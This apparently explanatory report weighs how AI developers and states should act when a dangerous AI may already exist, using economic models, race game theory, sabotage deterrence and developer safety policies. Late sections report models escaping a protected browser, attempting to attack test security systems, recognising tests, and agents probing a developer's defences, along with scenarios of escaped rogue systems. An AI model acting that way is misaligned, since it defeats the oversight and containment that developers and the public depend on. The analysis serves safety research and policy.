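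In the pandemic example for this theorem, the disease is much deadlier after a breakdown. The planner starts with 230 infections, about the number she would choose if no breakdown were possible. If she knows that one is coming, the paper's formula lowers the target to 13. With any legacy above zero, she begins with a complete lockdown and gradually relaxes it, and infections eventually return to 230. Simulations with legacies of 10%, 50% and 90% all end at the same level, but the lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is higher.

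Liski and Salanié use these results to interpret how the Nordic countries responded to Covid-19. Sweden had fairly lenient rules, while Finland and Norway acted early and strictly, although all three had similar health systems and values. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could contain the virus and that lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. On this interpretation, Sweden believed the legacy was high, while its neighbours believed it was low. By late 2022 people in these countries had similar levels of exposure and immunity, and excess deaths over the three years were comparable.

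The interpretation is plausible, but nobody measured what the governments believed about the legacy. A government that believed in a high legacy could equally have chosen a strict lockdown if it thought fewer infections would limit the harm. Two people who agree about π can therefore favor opposite policies if they disagree about whether cutting back would help.

### When nobody can go back

Many decisions have no equivalent of a lockdown. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) study a planner whose actions each bring an immediate benefit and add permanently to a stock. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time jumps from zero to a constant level. The catastrophe ends all further benefits. The planner doesn't know when she passes the tipping point, and nothing she does afterwards affects the risk. If she knew she had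 passed it, she would choose the action with the greatest immediate benefit.

Three effects shape what she does while she is unsure:

- The irreversibility effect makes her act cautiously as long as the tipping point may lie ahead, because she can't take back anything she adds to the stock.
- The pseudo-learning effect makes her more cautious as time passes. If she survives, it is more likely that the tipping point is still ahead of her, so she has more to protect.
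- The end-of-support effect makes her bolder near the highest level at which the tipping point could be. By then she is almost sure that she has passed it.

One of Guillouet and Martimort's examples is close to the problem of a dangerous AI that may already be running. A decision-maker thinks there is a 90% chance that the tipping point is at zero, in which case she has passed it before she starts. Otherwise, it is at a stock of 10. They compare her with a planner who knows that it is at 10. The action with the greatest immediate benefit has a size of 2.

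| | Certain that the tipping point is ahead | 90% chance of having already passed it |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.59 | 1.85 |
| Time taken to reach a stock of 10 | 24.7 | 18.3 |

The unsure planner starts with an action three times as large, because her caution is 90% likely to be pointless. But in this example a catastrophe would come quickly if she had passed the tipping point, so she soon learns a lot from surviving. Her probability of having passed it falls from 90% to 55% after two periods and to about 6% after 4.9. From then until she reaches 10, she acts more cautiously than the other planner. By that time she has also used up more of the distance to the tipping point.

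The end-of-support effect is hardly noticeable here, since the last actions before 10 differ by about one part in 200,000. The effect matters more if the tipping point could be anywhere within a range, because as the planner nears the top of the range, she becomes almost certain that she has already passed the tipping point.

A planner who thinks the tipping point is just ahead has a reason to slow down. Guillouet and Martimort find that, under some technical conditions, making an early tipping point slightly more likely lowers the planner's first actions. But if she thinks she may already have passed the tipping point, that can be a reason to speed up. Knowing only that the danger is greater than people think is therefore not enough to decide between slowing down and speeding up.

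The effect of a period without a catastrophe also depends on whether the planner can go back. In Liski and Salanié's second theorem, she retreats when worried and relaxes as the quiet continues. In *Acting in the Darkness*, she starts boldly because she may have nothing left to save, and a quiet period gives her a reason to be careful.

That policy is hard to stick to because a decision-maker must keep track of the whole history, not just the current stock. A companion paper, *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), argues that setting caps on early actions in advance can work better than leaving the decision to officials with biased beliefs.

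### Applying the results to AI

None of these economists applied their results to a dangerous AI that may already exist. The application below extends their reasoning and uses invented figures, and they might not accept all of it.

The stock could be the capability of the most advanced AI, combined with how widely people have deployed it. Suppose developers have raised it steadily for five years, and that in each of those years there was initially a 6% chance that they would cross the threshold. No catastrophe has occurred. This is the legacy now and after two more quiet years:

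| | Legacy if λ is 0.5 a year | Legacy if λ is 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 14% | 25% |
| Two more quiet years at the same pace | 17% | 34% |
| Two quiet years without going further | 5% | 22% |

If development continues, two years without a catastrophe are not reassuring, because each new step in capability raises the probability that a dangerous system already exists faster than the time without a catastrophe lowers it. The probability falls over such a period only if the steps stop or become much smaller. This is a reason to pause even if researchers learn nothing during the pause, though two years would lower the probability only slightly if dangerous systems act slowly.

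The choice between going further, staying put and retreating depends on what another step would do to a catastrophe that is already on its way. Suppose one more step in capability would bring benefits worth 5. If no dangerous system exists, the step has a 2% chance of creating one that would do damage of 1,000, for an expected cost of 20. If one does exist, the step might add to the damage, make no difference or reduce it:

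| What one more step does to the expected damage from an existing dangerous system | Stay put if p is | Above that |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 30 | Below 17% | Retreat |
| Makes no difference | Below 75% | Go further |
| Removes 100 | Below 12.5% | Go further |

These figures consider only a single step forward or back, and they are already discounted for delay.

The top row is like the second theorem and seems to best describe a developer's doubts about its own deployed model. The more computers the model can reach and the more people depend on it, the more harm it could do. Withdrawing it would reduce that harm even if the developer never found out whether the model was dangerous.

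The middle row, fatalism, applies to a system that has already escaped. A developer that took its own products off the market would do little to limit an escaped copy. But p has to be very high before fatalism justifies another step, and the step doesn't make anyone safer. It only lets people enjoy its benefits for as long as they can. A developer also keeps much of the profit from a new model while everyone shares the harm, so it will find this argument more attractive than society should.

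The case for racing to build a protective AI belongs in the bottom row. Liski and Salanié's theorems do not cover it, because they assume that damage never falls as the stock rises. In their pandemic example, extra infections can't help anyone survive the breakdown. Advocates of racing claim that extra capability would help people survive a dangerous AI. If so, D′ would be negative, the part of the stopping condition that represents an existing danger would count as a benefit of going further, and QD would be above QN. Anyone who cites the fatalism result in support of racing is therefore relying on a model that rules out their main claim. As with defensive AI earlier, they first need to show that a stronger AI would reduce the damage, and by how much. If the step removed only 20 from the expected damage instead of 100, p would have to be above 37.5%.

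Going back is also harder for AI than for infections, because only part of the stock can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model from the public, disconnect it from the internet or return to an older version, but it can't recall weights that other people have copied or make its researchers forget how they trained the model. Retreating first and returning later is therefore a realistic policy for deployment. For published weights and methods, the planner in *Acting in the Darkness* is a better guide, but her early boldness made sense only because she was 90% sure that caution was pointless. A developer whose p is 10% has much more to lose from an irreversible step.

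Economists studying new technologies reach similar conclusions about such steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) finds that restraint has an option value, like that described earlier, when people can learn about an irreversible technology either by developing it or by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that if society learns about the risks over time, adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

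A retreat can also be more useful for AI than for a pandemic, because researchers can use the time to build up safety knowledge. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Safety knowledge lowers the hazard from every later model. A pause stops the transition risk but not the state risk.

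In Gan's scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The laboratory could instead put all its computing power into safety for a time, then follow the original development path. Its computing power would have grown by then, so development would need a smaller share and the rest could go to safety. One such plan would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. Customers would lose about 13% of the value of five years of services. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement and is not based on data, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

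Gan's model resembles the older hazard-rate approach. The risk depends on capability, the pace of development and safety knowledge, so a month without a catastrophe is no evidence that the laboratory has not yet crossed a threshold. Combining the two ideas would strengthen the case for retreating first, because the developer would return with a lower legacy and safer methods for its next step.

Returning to the old level might still be less safe than in Liski and Salanié's model, where levels the planner has already tried carry no new risk. If a company withdraws an AI model and brings it back two years later, the AI may have more powerful tools to use and more systems to reach. The same deployment could then cross a threshold that it didn't cross before.

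In both models, the planner's actions also have no effect on the delay before the catastrophe. But a dangerous AI might act early if its developer cut its access gradually, just as it might if it faced a stronger rival, so the developer should cut its access quickly and all at once.

Finally, the planner in these models controls the whole stock. A single developer can withdraw its own model and stop training new ones, but the chance that somebody has crossed the threshold may still rise if its rivals keep setting records.

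## Does competition between developers or states change the answer?

A developer that stops training cannot make its rivals stop, and its fear of those rivals may change how much risk it is willing to take. The added risk (r) depends on how well the developer understands its new system and, in a race, also on how much testing it skips to finish first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

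A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping a few precautions.

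Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. It depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
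| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, two teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time. If one team cut its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point, but it would also add one point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut.

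If the teams know one another's capabilities, the weaker one can see how many precautions it would have to drop to catch up, and the leader has to drop enough of its own to stay ahead. When e is 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

A spy who reports a rival's progress can therefore make a race more dangerous. In this model, a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But a team that already knows its own capability may do less harm if it also learns its rival's, as in the last row.

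### The case for racing

Many people who want to race accept that AI is dangerous, but think it would be more dangerous in the hands of a hostile government and that restraint by one country would not stop another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Also in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

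According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing usually starts from four assumptions:

- Somebody can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing, or probably will.

Advocates fear that second place would be permanent because of the second assumption. Suppose a rival is six months ahead. If AI capability doubles once a year, the rival's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as yours. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. With that lead, the rival might be able to disable your nuclear weapons before you caught up. Advocates therefore see the possibility that a rival already has such a system as a reason to hurry.

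They also think racing can help safety because, like Bostrom, they expect safety research to speed up once a powerful model exists. Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on alignment.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose racing but give an example of why a government might choose it. Suppose American leaders think building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build.

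This conclusion assumes that China won't build if the United States succeeds. If there were still a 10% chance that China would build a system with the same consequences, the total risk from building would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and the United States would gain almost nothing by building. The conclusion also depends on how bad domination is. If the 20% consists of a 5% risk of losing control and a 15% risk of domination, building is better only if domination is more than a third as bad as losing control.

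Taken together, the two fears behind racing also weaken the case for it. If a rival already has the system and second place is permanent, hurrying cannot win the race. Racing makes sense if the rival is close but has not finished. It might also make sense if the second country can still catch up, but then a safer system built slightly later might do just as well.

### Would the winner be safe?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. If an American project would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack it before it is finished.

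Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid that danger and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project that needs so many chips and researchers and so much electricity would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States could not spare time for safety.

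They also think control would be a problem. AI gives one country a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for anyone else to keep up, and that leaves researchers very little time to learn how to control it. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

The argument about war is the least certain of these. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

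Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. A country might need to be many generations ahead to get one, and its rivals could steal its models or train their own on its models' answers. They rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five protects against the most determined state spies. But if models are that easy to steal, a developer also has more reason to fear that a rival already has its best one.

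They also point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each model before a more capable one replaces it. Tests also become less useful, because discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if nobody is willing to stop. Even perfect alignment would not prevent misuse, preventive war or a gradual transfer of power to machines.

The benefit of Aschenbrenner's plan to spend the lead on safety depends on how fast research reduces the risk and how much risk the haste to gain the lead adds. As an illustration, if research halves the added risk every year, six months of it lowers a 10% risk to about 7%. If research cuts the risk by only a tenth a year, six months lowers it to 9.5%. But if haste had already raised the risk from 10% to 15%, even the faster research would only bring it down to almost 11%. Rendall and colleagues also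 doubt that the US government would use the time for safety, since it has shown little concern about alignment.

### Is a race a prisoner's dilemma?

Advocates of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, like the game between people and AIs described earlier, so that racing pays whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. These are the payoffs to one side, including a revised set from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum:

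| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| You race alone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Your rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If q is the probability that a rival holds back, then with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is above one ninth, or about 11%. That is why they think an agreement could work without perfect verification. But the 11% depends on the assumed payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 50%.

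In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Racing is therefore still dominant in the sense defined earlier, although they write that it no longer is. Restraint needs some further advantage, such as benefits from cooperation or a lower chance that the rival will race, and they argue for both. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what.

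Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a loss of control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest. Their paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. A winner that paused has no chance of losing control, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

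Suppose the two states are equally capable and W is 1, so losing safely is worth nothing. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races alone, its chance rises to 82% in the model's main case. With C at 3, the payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by copying its rival, so this is a trust dilemma. Pausing is better if the rival is more than about 48% likely to pause.

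The game changes with C. From the paper's formulas, these are the limits for two equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty about what it takes to win (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two limits, the outcome depends on trust. States can agree on a pause more easily when the prize for winning is smaller or when they are less certain that extra speed will decide who wins, because each state then gains less by racing.

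If one state is well ahead, it may be willing to pause even though its rival is racing. With a capability gap of 0.2, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is likely to win anyway and has little reason to add risk, while the weaker state sees racing as its only real chance of winning. When C is above that range, the weaker state does better to pause too.

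Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly recognise how bad a loss of control would be. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows more concern, but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

Their model also assumes that nothing dangerous exists yet, so a joint pause carries no risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that a system nobody controls has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during the pause, and that racing would remove the danger at once. With C at 3, the value of a joint pause would fall from 0.50 to about 0.33, no better than racing alone. Even a fairly small existing danger could therefore undermine an agreement to pause if leaders believed that a hurried new system would stop it. Little evidence supports that belief, as the discussion of defensive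 AI showed.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence instead of a race. A state that loses control of its AI endangers every state, and one that keeps control may dominate the others, so rivals have a reason to disable its AI project in either case. They could secretly interfere with a training run, attack the project's computers over the internet or bomb its data centre. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

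In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint is worth 3. If a state gets nothing when its project is sabotaged, the threat of sabotage deters it from racing once sabotage has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. Rivals who discover half of all secret projects and disable half of those they discover would have exactly a 25% chance. If they discovered only a third and still disabled half of those, the chance would be about 17%, and the state would do better to race.

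Deterrence therefore depends on knowing what the other side has. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that states have no clear limits to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop progress. Better algorithms and chips may eventually let a state build dangerous AI without a huge data centre that rivals could attack.

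Poor information also leads to attacks on the wrong target. Suppose 2% of data centres contain a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies recognise 80% of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of the other centres. Among 1,000 data centres, the agencies would correctly suspect 16 and wrongly suspect 49, so about three quarters of their suspicions would be false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a missile strike on a wrongly suspected data centre could lead to nuclear war.

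Sabotage is even less useful if the rival has already built the system. Bombing the data centre that trained a model would not destroy copies stored elsewhere, and it would give the rival a reason to use them. A state that thinks its rival may already have a dangerous system can't rely on the threat of sabotage to deter the rival from building one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI endangered their survival. The original proposal includes ways to make these threats less dangerous, such as agreed steps of escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for a crisis, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding out what AI a rival has.

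### When nobody controls the dangerous system

A threat can influence a government that controls a dangerous AI. If no government controls the AI, there is nobody to threaten and every country is at risk, so the interests of rival states are much closer. Players in the RAND exercise recognised this and wanted China's help against a rogue AI.

States can share some defences without giving up much. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share ways to prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Countries could similarly share alignment methods, software fixes and the signs they use to recognise a rogue AI.

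Competing governments would find it harder to share a stronger AI that could track down the rogue one. A system that can search the world's computers for a rogue AI can also search them for military secrets, so each government would want to control the system, or at least have one of its own.

Suppose the existence probability (p) of an uncontrolled system is 10%, and that it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody builds a hunter. One hunter would cut that to 20% and has an added risk of 2%. Two hunters would cut it to 15%, but each adds its own 2%:

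| What the two countries do | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Build nothing | 95.0% |
| Build one hunter together | 96.0% |
| Build one each | 94.6% |

Building one shared AI to remove the existing danger makes everyone safer, but if two states each build their own, everyone is worse off than if neither had built one. Even if the two AIs together removed the existing danger completely, the result would be no better than with one.

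Countries would need a lot of trust to share an AI that hunts for a rogue AI. Katzke and Futerman discuss work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. A joint search for a rogue AI is an extreme case of this problem, since each country would have to let a powerful system into its networks. Each country might also suspect that the rogue AI secretly belonged to the other.

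Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about checking whether a country is building superintelligence, because the data centres would be easy to see and to tell apart from most civilian ones. Their argument looks less convincing now that companies sell some of their most advanced models and keep others for internal use. An inspector could find a large data centre without learning what was being trained there. An agreement would work best if inspectors checked that each side was keeping its promise without revealing how capable its models were, since *Racing to the Precipice* shows that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

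### Acting on a mistaken belief

In a trust dilemma, a false report can start a race that neither side wants. In the earlier example with C at 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 48% likely to pause too. A state that puts this chance at 70% will pause. If a false intelligence report lowers its estimate to 40%, it will race. Its rival then notices and starts racing too.

The rival's decision to race in response is very weak evidence of what it was doing before, because a rival that had been holding back would have been about as likely to respond the same way. The first state may nevertheless now feel sure that the report was right.

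People disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign of this in China's public statements or actions. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative about such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may benefit if the government fears China. The United States has also allowed some exports of advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

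On the other side, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, points to the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2025 its chief executive announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's ambitions don't establish its government's policy. Equally, the lack of a visible government programme is only weak evidence that there is no secret one. A government can reasonably be unsure whether China has such a programme, but it should consider how its own would look to China.

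Mistakes are more dangerous when there are many developers. Rendall and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers independently consider whether the danger is so great that they must build a stronger AI. If building would be a mistake and each has a 10% chance of making it, the chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%.

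The developers could reduce this risk by agreeing that nobody will build unless several of them think it is necessary. But the same agreement could prevent them from building when they should. Suppose that when a stronger AI really is needed, each developer has a 40% chance of recognising it:

| Developers who must agree | Chance of building by mistake | Chance of building when needed |
|---|---|---|
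| One of five | 41% | 92% |
| Two of five | 8% | 66% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 32% |

A developer can also learn from what the others decide, even if they have no agreement. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a stronger AI is needed. If its own evidence favours building, that chance rises to 31%. If it then learns that the other four examined their own evidence and decided not to build, the chance falls to 8%. A developer should therefore ask why nobody else has acted before it acts alone.

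These figures assume that the developers make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same false report, the chance that somebody builds by mistake may be closer to 10% than 41%, but all five may build at once. The others' restraint would also be much weaker evidence. A developer also can't learn from rivals that keep their decisions secret.

### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of people building a dangerous technology because they feared that an enemy might already be building it. German chemists had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. The Manhattan Project, which followed in 1942, cost about 0.4% of American GDP, according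 to Hendrycks and colleagues.

The fear was reasonable, but the German programme was much smaller than the Allies thought. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies had no reliable way to know this until late 1944, when the American intelligence mission Alsos reached Strasbourg and found German physicists' papers. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

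The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then American leaders had other reasons to want the bomb, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. The project also had factories, staff and a nearly finished weapon. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. An AI developer that starts building because it fears a rival could find it just as hard to stop once that fear has gone.

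The physicists had also considered an added risk, that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than take that chance. The physicists went ahead after calculations convinced them it would not happen. AI developers have no comparable theory from which to calculate r.

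The United States won the race to build the atomic bomb, but that did not keep the Soviet Union from catching up. Soviet spies had passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Advocates of racing can answer that AI might improve much faster than nuclear weapons did, so a four-year lead could be decisive.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project early in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb, he decided he no longer had a reason to stay. People often describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

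In a 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that some of his colleagues had stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He had to leave without telling them his real reason. They were told he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, so his departure gave them no cause to reconsider their own work.

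## What have developers done when they could not rule out danger?

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb. AI developers rarely get news that clear, so they often have to act without knowing whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have written policies for that situation, and both companies had to use them in 2025 and 2026.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

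Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that, as of May 2025, the company had to add this protection if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one.

This makes sense when the loss from taking precautions is small compared with the harm they could prevent. Suppose a precaution involves a loss of c but would avert a loss of L if the model is dangerous, which has probability p. Skipping the precaution has an expected loss of p × L, so it is worth taking when p is above c/L. If L is 100 times c, the threshold is 1%. A developer that puts p at 5% should then take the precaution, although it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold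 doubles to 2%.

A developer needs strong evidence to get below such a low limit. Suppose the probability that its model is dangerous starts at 20%, and harmless models pass a safety test 95% of the time. A single pass brings that probability below 1% only if dangerous models pass less than about 4% of the time. If a model can recognise tests, its developer may never be able to rule out danger this way.

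The formula must be corrected if the precaution is itself a stronger AI, because that AI has a probability r of causing the same loss. Using it then carries an expected loss of at least r × L, so the limit on p is at least r. With r at 5%, the earlier example gave a limit of 16%. Under this rule, the case for locks and monitors, which seldom cause the disaster they are meant to prevent, is therefore much stronger than the case for building a new system.

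Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but released it with them. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards against people using the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and against criminals stealing its weights. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic also restricted outbound network traffic to help detect and prevent such theft.

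Preparing early made the precaution easier to take. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company started work on the safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. A developer that starts only after a worrying test result has to delay the release or release the model without the safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In June 2025 OpenAI announced stronger safeguards because its models were approaching the High level in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definite evidence that it had reached that level. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

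In all of these cases the developer released the model. The "cannot rule out" rule affected how the developer released it but did not require the developer to stop building.

The rule is also only as strict as its thresholds, which the company can change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 forum post, says Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, but its policy did not publicly define that standard. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even if the new system was better, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 without a public definition of ASL-4.

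### From "cannot rule out" to confirmed

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a developer applying the rule before it knew whether its model was dangerous. On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

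A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Before it had proof of danger, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

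The rating measures only what Astra can do. To test what it tends to do, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

This is a large improvement, but a limited number of tests without an attempt can't establish that the rate is zero. If Astra made the attempt 3% of the time, for example, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 100 tests. Even a 1% rate would matter if the model ran as 1,200 agents at once, the number METR counted in the Hugging Face case, because about 12 of them would make an attempt. The result would also be weaker evidence if Astra recognised the tests.

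OpenAI released Astra in early September but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. This approach fits the argument that defenders gain from early access to a model that finds software flaws. But OpenAI warns that its safety checks may sometimes block legitimate defensive work, so the precaution can weaken security as well as cost money.

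### Pauses and restarts

A developer that suspects during training that a model is dangerous also has to decide whether to keep training it. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run.

| What stopped | When | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July attack | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
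| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after agents had tested its defences |
| The first stage of training for Anthropic's next model | November to January at the earliest | Enough progress on security and alignment |

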